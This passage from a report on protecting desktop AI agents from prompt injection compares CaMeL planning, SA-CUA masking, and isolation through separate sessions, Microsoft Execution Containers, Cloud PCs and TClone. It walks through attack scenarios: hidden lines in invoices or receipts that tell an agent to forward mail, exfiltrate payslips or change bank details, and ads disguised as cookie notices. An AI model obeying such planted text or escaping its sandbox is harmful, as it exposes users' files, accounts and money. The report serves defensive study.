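Instead of asking the user about more actions, some researchers limit the agent's possible actions before it reads anything an outsider wrote. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted a design called CaMeL, which divides the agent between two models. For the invoice task, it would work like this:

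1. The planning model receives the user's request but no screenshot. It writes a complete program for the task, with branches for situations it expects, such as a closed spreadsheet.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the invoice total or the position of cell B7, a second model finds it in a screenshot. This model can't add steps to the program.
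4. The interpreter types the total into the cell, or uses the second model's answers to choose between branches that the planner has already written.

Only the second model sees the hidden line about forwarding other invoices. The planner wrote no step that sends mail, so the agent can't send any, however persuasive the line is. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity, which means outsiders can't change which actions the program contains or the order they run in.

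Planning without seeing the screen is difficult. In an earlier test of CaMeL with named operations, the average plan had about 52 lines and 5 tool calls. The desktop version needed 213 lines, 41 calls and 40 branches, and about half of a typical plan was fallback steps that never ran. On 60 tasks, telling the planner to observe the screen, verify its assumptions and only then act raised the share solved within three attempts from 18.3% to 58.3%.

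Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They got that figure by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 OSWorld tasks, apparently the ones it had solved without the protection, and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the protected agent solved 28.4% of the tasks. The lower figure is a better guide to everyday work because a user can't make a payment five times and keep the best result.

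The design also can't guarantee that the second model correctly reports what is on the screen. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call Branch Steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. An agent whose plan includes a step for closing such notices clicks on the advertisement and opens the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure stopped the attack for one type of advertisement but not another. A check by additional models failed against advertisements with altered pixels.

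These attacks were limited to the browser and assumed an attacker who could roughly predict the plan. They can exploit only actions already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues expect a money transfer to be harder to redirect than a routine click, because the attacker would have to deceive the second model several times in a coordinated way.

Because the plan exists before the agent acts, the user could approve it once instead of answering requests throughout the task. Few accountants would read 213 lines of code, but an accountant could check a short list of the programs, websites and recipients the plan involves.

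### Masking what outsiders wrote

Seip and colleagues show the planner only the parts of the screen that outsiders can't influence. Their system, SA-CUA, first masks the content of every window. It then uses rules based on the accessibility tree to uncover text that the website's operator or the program's maker controls. Emails, forum posts and files from the internet mostly stay masked, and the system blocks clicks and typing in masked areas.

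A second model, which can't take actions, reads the masked material. It may return only a value of a fixed type, such as a date or an email address. The planner can't read the value or use it in an important action until software has checked it against something the attacker doesn't control.

Suppose the invoice contains a request to send a payment confirmation to an address that differs from the supplier's by one letter. A check that only tests whether the value is a valid email address would accept it. SA-CUA can look up the supplier in the user's contact book and reject any address that doesn't match. The component that decides which address to expect never receives the one in the invoice, so text in the invoice can't make it accept the wrong address. This can catch some of the false values that pass checks on whether an action fits the task.

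SA-CUA also moves some of the user's effort to before the agent starts. A classifier returns tasks that are too vague to check, so the user would probably have to add details to a request like "Deal with the invoices in my inbox."

The table gives results with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-source model, as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs, while completion is averaged over the runs.

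| Test | Measure | Unprotected agent | CaMeL design | SA-CUA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 tasks with injected instructions | Attacks that succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 tasks with false values | Attacks that succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| 36 harmless OSWorld tasks | Tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
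| 99 harmless website tasks | Tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA's 86.2% makes it look better than it is. On harmless work, it completed only a little over half as many tasks as the unprotected agent, partly because several of those tasks require the agent to act on information it can't verify. With a different planner, GPT-5.6-Luna, it also used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that models process), or 4.2 times as many when the software could reuse earlier computation.

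The CaMeL design did much worse in the tests by Seip and colleagues than in those by Foerster and colleagues. The two groups used different models, tasks and settings, and researchers rarely tune a rival system as carefully as their own. Still, the single-attempt results from Foerster and colleagues also show a large loss, so the gap between the two designs is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

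SA-CUA's security depends on masking the right content. In 160 screen captures containing about 6,500 pieces of free text that outsiders could influence, its rules exposed none of that text. They also hid between 62% and 77% of the trustworthy content, depending on which model wrote the rules. The system still has to trust some outside sources. Seip and colleagues used GitHub to verify certain values, even though anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise have been impossible. SA-CUA doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still include private information in an otherwise legitimate message.

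If SA-CUA's masking is correct, an attacker gains nothing by writing a more persuasive message. Relying on a better-trained model instead may seem more practical. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude with its normal safeguards. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, while Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to an impostor with a lookalike address. Opus 5's result is impressive, but it comes from only ten fixed attacks.

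The stricter design is therefore worth its drawbacks mainly for repetitive work where the agent can check values against trusted records, such as matching invoices to purchase orders. With this design, the agent can't safely find and buy a laptop that meets certain conditions, because the only evidence that a laptop qualifies may be the seller's own description, which somebody has to check before the agent pays.

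## Separate accounts, sessions and machines for agents

Approvals and planning rules limit what an agent does on a desktop that holds all the user's files and logins. Isolation moves the agent to a separate account, session or machine that holds fewer of them. If the user's mail isn't open there and the agent can't sign in to it, an instruction hidden in an invoice can't make the agent send mail from the user's account.

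### How much of a computer a task uses

Most tasks need very little of the computer. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) recorded the files and system calls (requests from a program to the core of the operating system) that an agent used in OSWorld tasks. An ordinary Linux machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. People who did the same tasks by hand also needed only a small part of the machine.

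The file count is the more useful of the two measurements. With a quarter of the system calls, an agent can still delete a folder or upload a document, because many harmless tasks need the same operations. Neither measurement covers online accounts, which for many users are the most valuable things an agent can reach.

### Five forms of isolation

A process sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on one program and anything it starts. The sandbox can restrict the program to certain folders or websites, but the program usually still runs in the user's session.

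A separate account gives the agent its own identity, files and settings. On Windows, however, a program running under the agent's account can generally still type into the user's windows if it appears on the user's desktop and both programs run at Medium integrity. This is because User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) compares integrity levels, not accounts.

A separate session, usually under a separate account, gives the agent its own desktop. The agent's clicks and keystrokes stay on that desktop, and its screenshots show only what is on it.

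A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on the user's real one and has its own operating system. Running the agent on a remote computer puts it on different hardware, often in a cloud provider's data centre.

The table shows what each form separates from the user on Windows.

| Form | Files | Network | Clipboard | Screen | Input | Signed-in accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
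| Process sandbox | Yes, outside the allowed folders | If the policy restricts it | If the policy blocks it | Only if the policy removes graphical access | If the policy blocks it | Saved logins only, if their files are off limits |
| Separate account on the user's desktop | Yes, except shared folders | No | No | No | No | Saved logins, but not windows already signed in |
| Separate account and session | Yes, except shared folders | No, unless a policy restricts it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone signs in there |
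| Virtual machine | Yes, except shared folders | Depends on its settings | Yes, unless sharing is on | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone signs in there |
| Remote computer | Yes, except synced or redirected folders | Off the user's local network, but often on a company's | Yes, unless sharing is on | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone signs in there |

A separate session changes the most for a desktop agent, because the agent no longer shares the user's screen, clipboard and input. Running the agent in a virtual machine or on a remote computer mainly makes that boundary harder to break.

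### Why a sandbox for commands does not confine clicks

Many agents run their shell commands in a process sandbox. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) reports that the command-line version of Codex uses sandboxing built into macOS and Linux, while Claude Cowork runs its agent inside a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. Users could easily conclude that the whole agent is confined.

Suppose the sandbox lets an agent's commands write only to a folder called Invoices. If the agent runs a command to delete a file in Documents, the operating system refuses because the request comes from a sandboxed process. But the agent can also open Documents in the file manager and click "Delete". The operating system allows this because the request comes from the file manager, which the user started at sign-in, outside the sandbox and with the user's full rights.

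Holmwood shows that process containers on Windows can block a program from injecting input, including clicks, and from using the clipboard. This suits a program that only needs to run code, but it would stop a desktop agent from working. The only way to confine an agent's clicks while still allowing them is to put the applications inside the sandbox with the agent.

Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, but when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real applications without a sandbox. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a similar split for coding agents, in which the agent runs in the user's session and its tool calls and code can run in containers. The page links to a demonstration in which Simular's agent Sai can write only to an approved folder when it runs shell commands. If an agent with that restriction clicked "Save as" in a word processor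 outside the container, the word processor could still write anywhere the user can.

### Agent workspace

In Microsoft's agent workspace, the applications an agent uses run inside the isolation boundary. The workspace has been in preview since late 2025, and Copilot Actions runs in it. Each agent has its own account and works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in their own session. The user can watch the agent and take over. If the user tries to shut down the PC while Copilot is working, Windows warns that someone else is using it.

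The agent has a standard account without administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Actions in the workspace run under that account, so Windows can distinguish them from the user's. On a desktop the agent shares with the user, a log may show only that the user's account deleted a file, not whether the user or the agent did it.

An administrator has to turn the feature on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. By default, the agent can use any application installed for all users. It can also request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The first preview granted read and write access to all six as soon as the feature was on. Later versions ask the user for consent, with three choices for each agent: always allow, ask every time or never allow.

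Those choices apply to all six folders together, and for most people these folders contain nearly everything they have written or saved. A user who picks "always allow" so that an agent can read one receipt also gives it access to their tax returns and family photographs. A better option is to refuse and share one folder with the agent's account, as the user would with another person on the computer. Moving the receipt to the computer's Public folder would also work, but agent accounts can read that folder by default, so every other agent could read the receipt too.

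Even with all six folders shared, the agent still lacks some of the access it would have on the user's desktop. Connectors, small programs that give an agent named operations, run in an agent session by default. According to Microsoft, they can't directly access the user's settings, stored credentials or open windows. They can use the internet, run programs in the agent's session and read user files once the user consents.

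A user's consent for a connector applies to the whole application that hosts it, which the user might not expect. If they let one connector read their files, every other connector in that application can read them too. Permission given to a calendar connector from a large company may therefore also cover a connector from a small company that the user installed last week.

Microsoft says agent workspace relies on recognised security boundaries and that the company will defend them under its usual rules for security updates. This promise is firmer than the one it now makes for Administrator Protection, and it is plausible because Windows has for decades separated the accounts of people who share a computer.

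### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) lets other developers isolate their agents in several of these ways. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced it as a preview in June, and it became generally available on 7 October. A developer writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations a program may use. MXC then picks a suitable container and has the operating system enforce the policy, which the agent can't control. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that can edit a website's files and can read but not change the server's configuration, whatever the model outputs.

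Process containers are the lightest kind and work on Windows, macOS and Linux. Session containers exist only on Windows. There are also Linux containers for Windows machines and small virtual machines (micro-VMs), which are still experimental, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*.

The source code that Microsoft published in June shows how a session container works. In Holmwood's account, MXC goes through these steps:

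1. It asks Windows to create a new account for the agent.
2. It shares the folders named in the policy with that account. The agent's account has no access to the user's private folders until this happens.
3. It starts a session for the account and runs the agent's program there.
4. When the work is finished, it stops the session and removes the account.

Because the agent runs under a separate account, Windows keeps it out of the real user's profile, settings and encrypted secrets without needing a rule for each. Sharing a folder with the agent also shares everything inside it, so the June version rejected requests to share a whole drive or the Windows directory.

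Microsoft says that separate sessions mitigate input injection, UI spoofing (showing false windows or dialogs) and data leaks between sessions. This is true of attacks between sessions. Xu's overlay attack, for example, needs a program in the same session as the agent, so malware in the user's session couldn't use it against an agent in a separate one. A hijacked agent also couldn't type into the user's password manager. Fake dialogs on web pages in the agent's own browser remain a risk.

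The June announcement limited the first release of session isolation to non-interactive sessions, so an agent that needs a desktop could not have used it. That limit is probably gone. Clubic reports that session containers now have a graphical environment, with a desktop and clipboard separate from the user's, and that agents can interact with applications in them. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* also recommends them for agents that need a graphical interface. Both are press accounts, so a developer should check that a session container accepts screenshots and clicks before designing a product around it. Windows can already give an agent its own desktop, as agent workspace does for Copilot Actions.

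A product can support MXC without isolating its screen control. Clubic names Codex among the products that support MXC, but OpenAI described its work with Microsoft in June as a way to generate and run code safely. On Windows, Codex clicks on the user's active desktop even when its code runs in a container. GitHub likewise adopted process isolation for code that the command-line version of Copilot generates.

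During the preview, Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It said that some MXC policies were too permissive and promised to fix them before the general release. The October announcement calls MXC a "managed execution boundary". That term describes MXC's purpose, so a company that depends on MXC should also find out whether Microsoft promises a security update when someone finds a way to bypass it.

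Writing a good policy takes some trial and error. If it is too strict, the agent gets stuck because it can't open a file it needs, and the developer may respond by allowing everything. MXC has a learning mode that blocks forbidden operations and records them, and a permissive mode that records them but lets them through. These records cover only process containers on Windows. The controls that Microsoft plans to give companies through Intune, its device management service, also start with process containers, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026). For now, the tools are better suited to agents that run code than to agents that use a mouse and keyboard.

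### Cloud PCs and other remote desktops

Windows 365 for Agents, generally available since June, runs the agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows computer that the customer manages in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft says these agents use the same Windows and browser interfaces as employees. This suits old business software with no API, provided the company can install it on the Cloud PC.

If someone compromises an agent running on a Cloud PC, the company can delete the machine and create a new one, and the employee's laptop needs no cleaning. Microsoft says the impact is contained to this disposable machine, but a Cloud PC that can open the company's accounting system can also be used to damage the company's accounts or make payments that deleting the machine would not reverse.

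The separation between a remote desktop and the user's computer also depends on the desktop's settings. When a person connects to watch the agent or take over, the connection can share the clipboard, USB devices and files between the two machines. Petri's *Windows 365 Introduces Trust‑Based Controls for Clipboard, USB, and File Redirection* describes rules that allow or block this sharing depending on who is connecting and from what device. Microsoft (2024) explained that companies can also limit clipboard sharing to one direction. If the clipboard is shared both ways, a password that the user copies on their own computer may become readable on the agent's machine. Sharing should be off by default on any machine that an agent uses.

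The harness also has to run inside the agent's separate account, session or machine. Suppose an agent runs on the user's laptop and works through a remote desktop window. The remote computer confines the applications in that window, but the harness still captures the laptop's screen and sends clicks to the laptop. If the window moves or loses focus, the next click or keystroke goes to the user's own programs. Windows 365 for Agents avoids this problem by running the agent on the Cloud PC itself.

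### macOS and Linux

Apple doesn't appear to offer an equivalent of agent workspace. MXC runs on macOS, but only with process containers, which use the built-in macOS sandbox and don't give the agent its own desktop.

A Mac user can set up something similar by creating a second account without administrator rights, signing in to it from another computer with Screen Sharing, and continuing to work in the first account. On a Mac with Apple silicon, they can instead run a second copy of macOS in a virtual machine. Both take more effort than turning on a Windows setting, and the user has to grant the agent its permissions and sign in to any accounts it needs. The virtual machine is the better choice for an agent that opens files from strangers, because the second account shares the user's copy of macOS.

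Linux has more of the parts needed to separate an agent from the user's desktop. An agent can work in a container, a group of processes with its own view of the files and network, but a container alone doesn't isolate a desktop. Huang and colleagues point out that if programs in a container draw their windows through the host computer's X11 or Wayland server, the windows, input and clipboard stay on the host.

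Huang and colleagues' system, TClone, runs a Wayland compositor inside each container, so each has its own display, pointer, clipboard and input stream. The user views the desktop over an encrypted web connection. The containers still share the host's Linux kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let an agent escape. Escaping from a virtual machine would be harder.

### The cost of copying a desktop

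An empty isolated desktop is safe, but it is inconvenient because it lacks the user's documents, open programs and settings. TClone copies a running desktop. It briefly freezes the programs, records their state and starts copies of them in a new container. The two desktops share memory and files until one of them changes something, and only the changed parts take up extra space. The agent can then work on the copy, try several approaches in parallel and discard the failed ones. At the end, the user's desktop either switches to the successful copy or merges in selected files.

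Huang and colleagues found that TClone copied a desktop up to 4.9 times faster than KVM, the virtual machine system built into Linux, and up to 3.4 times faster than CRIU, a tool that saves and restores running programs. Whole tasks finished up to 1.9 times faster with TClone than with KVM, and up to 1.5 times faster than with CRIU.

These figures give a rough idea of how much time copying takes. If copying takes up a share f of a task and becomes k times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

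S = 1 / (1 − f + f/k).

The value of f is about 60% for KVM (S = 1.9, k = 4.9) and about 47% for CRIU (S = 1.5, k = 3.4). The published numbers are best cases and may not all come from the same tasks, but the result fits the researchers' finding that calls to the AI model took less than half the time with either tool.

The gap between CRIU and TClone grew with the number of copies. With 16 at once, CRIU took more than 50 seconds and used about 14 GB of memory, while TClone took about 10 seconds and used 9 GB. The test machine was an ordinary desktop PC with 32 GB of memory.

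This overhead matters for an agent that repeatedly copies its desktop to explore alternatives or recover from mistakes. An agent that uses one isolated desktop for a whole task incurs it only once, so the slowness of ordinary virtual machines is a poor reason to run that agent on the user's own desktop. Most people also can't use TClone yet, because it needs a modified Linux kernel.

Copying a live desktop is a security risk because the copy includes the browser's logins and any stored keys. Discarding the copy undoes damage to files, but it can't take back a password the agent has already sent to an attacker. TClone reduces this risk by recording which files and system calls a person uses in each application and limiting the agent's copy to those. The limits work for many applications, but they are incomplete because agents also use scripts and automation tools that people don't. Tasks that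 change the operating system or install software need a separate policy.

### What stays within reach

Isolation doesn't protect the accounts that the agent is signed in to. Many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens mail, files, payroll and other services, so signing the agent in to one service may sign it in to all of them. A company can avoid this by giving the agent its own identity, with access only to what it needs. Microsoft plans to give agents identities in Entra, its sign-in service for companies, which could make this easier.

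A hijacked agent can read the files in shared folders and, if it has write access, leave a malicious file there for the user to open later. If the user double-clicks that file, it runs with the user's rights, even though the agent never left its own session. Windows grants agents write access to Desktop and Downloads along with the other four folders. It is safer to share the source documents as read-only and have the agent save its results in a separate folder, where the user expects to find only those results.

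Most isolated agents also need internet access, at least to reach the websites they work on. Without network rules, an agent that can read a document can send it anywhere. Limiting the agent to a list of permitted sites helps, but an attacker may still be able to receive data through one of them, for example if anyone can post or open an account there. A virtual machine may also be able to reach printers and storage drives on a home network, and a Cloud PC may be able to reach a company's internal servers.

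Finally, the boundary can have flaws. A separate session shares the Windows kernel with the user's session, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls both. To escape a virtual machine, an attacker has to find a flaw in the software that runs it (the hypervisor) or in something the virtual machine shares with the host. A remote computer has no such path to the user's files, but its provider or administrator can generally reach everything on it. One reason Microsoft gives for developing micro-VMs is research showing that AI models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

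No form of isolation can undo an email or a payment once it has been sent, so asking for the user's approval just before a payment is as useful in a virtual machine as on the user's own desktop. Huang and colleagues suggest cutting off the network while the agent tries things out, delaying actions that affect outside systems until the agent has finished, or asking the user before those actions take effect.

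### An agent that files expenses

Suppose an employee asks an agent to enter 12 travel receipts from the Downloads folder in the company's expenses website. A hidden line in one hotel receipt tells the agent to find the employee's payslips and passport scan, upload them to an outside site and change the bank account that receives the reimbursement, and the agent follows these instructions.

If an agent runs on the employee's own desktop and is approved to use the browser and file manager, it can open the payslips in Documents, use the expenses website where the browser is already signed in, and reach the employee's mail and bank in other tabs. The employee may notice what the agent is doing, but only if they are watching.

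In its own session, the agent starts without the employee's browser, so it can't reach the mail and bank tabs. It finds the payslips as easily as before if the employee allowed access to the six folders, but finds none if they put the receipts in a separate folder and shared only that. In both cases the agent can change the bank account, because it has to be signed in to the expenses website to do its job.

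An agent on a remote machine has only the files copied to it. The employee can upload the 12 receipts and leave the payslips on the laptop. But many companies sync an employee's documents to every computer the employee signs in to, so if the Cloud PC uses the employee's own account, syncing may copy the payslips there too.

| What the hijacked agent could reach | Employee's desktop | Own session | Remote machine |
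| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 12 receipts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payslips and passport scan in Documents | Yes | Only if the employee shared the six folders | Only if someone copied or synced them |
| Open mail and bank tabs | Yes | No | No |
| Text the employee copies | Yes | No | Only if the clipboard is shared |
| Bank details on the expenses website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other services with the same company login | Yes | Yes, unless the agent has its own limited identity | Yes, unless the agent has its own limited identity |
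| Devices on the employee's home network | Usually | Usually | No |
| An outside site to send data to | Yes | Yes, unless a policy blocks it | Yes, unless a policy blocks it |

For this task, the separate session gives most of the benefit if the employee shares one folder instead of six. A remote machine adds protection against a flaw in Windows and keeps the agent off the home network. These protections matter more if the agent also has to install software or open attachments from unknown senders. However, using a remote machine requires sending the receipts to another computer and paying for that computer.

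The bank account is exposed in all three cases, so the company still needs a limited login for the agent or a fingerprint check before payment details change. With either measure in place and only the receipts folder shared, the hidden line could still get the agent to upload the hotel bills or file a false claim. The employee or a manager could catch a false claim before the company pays it.
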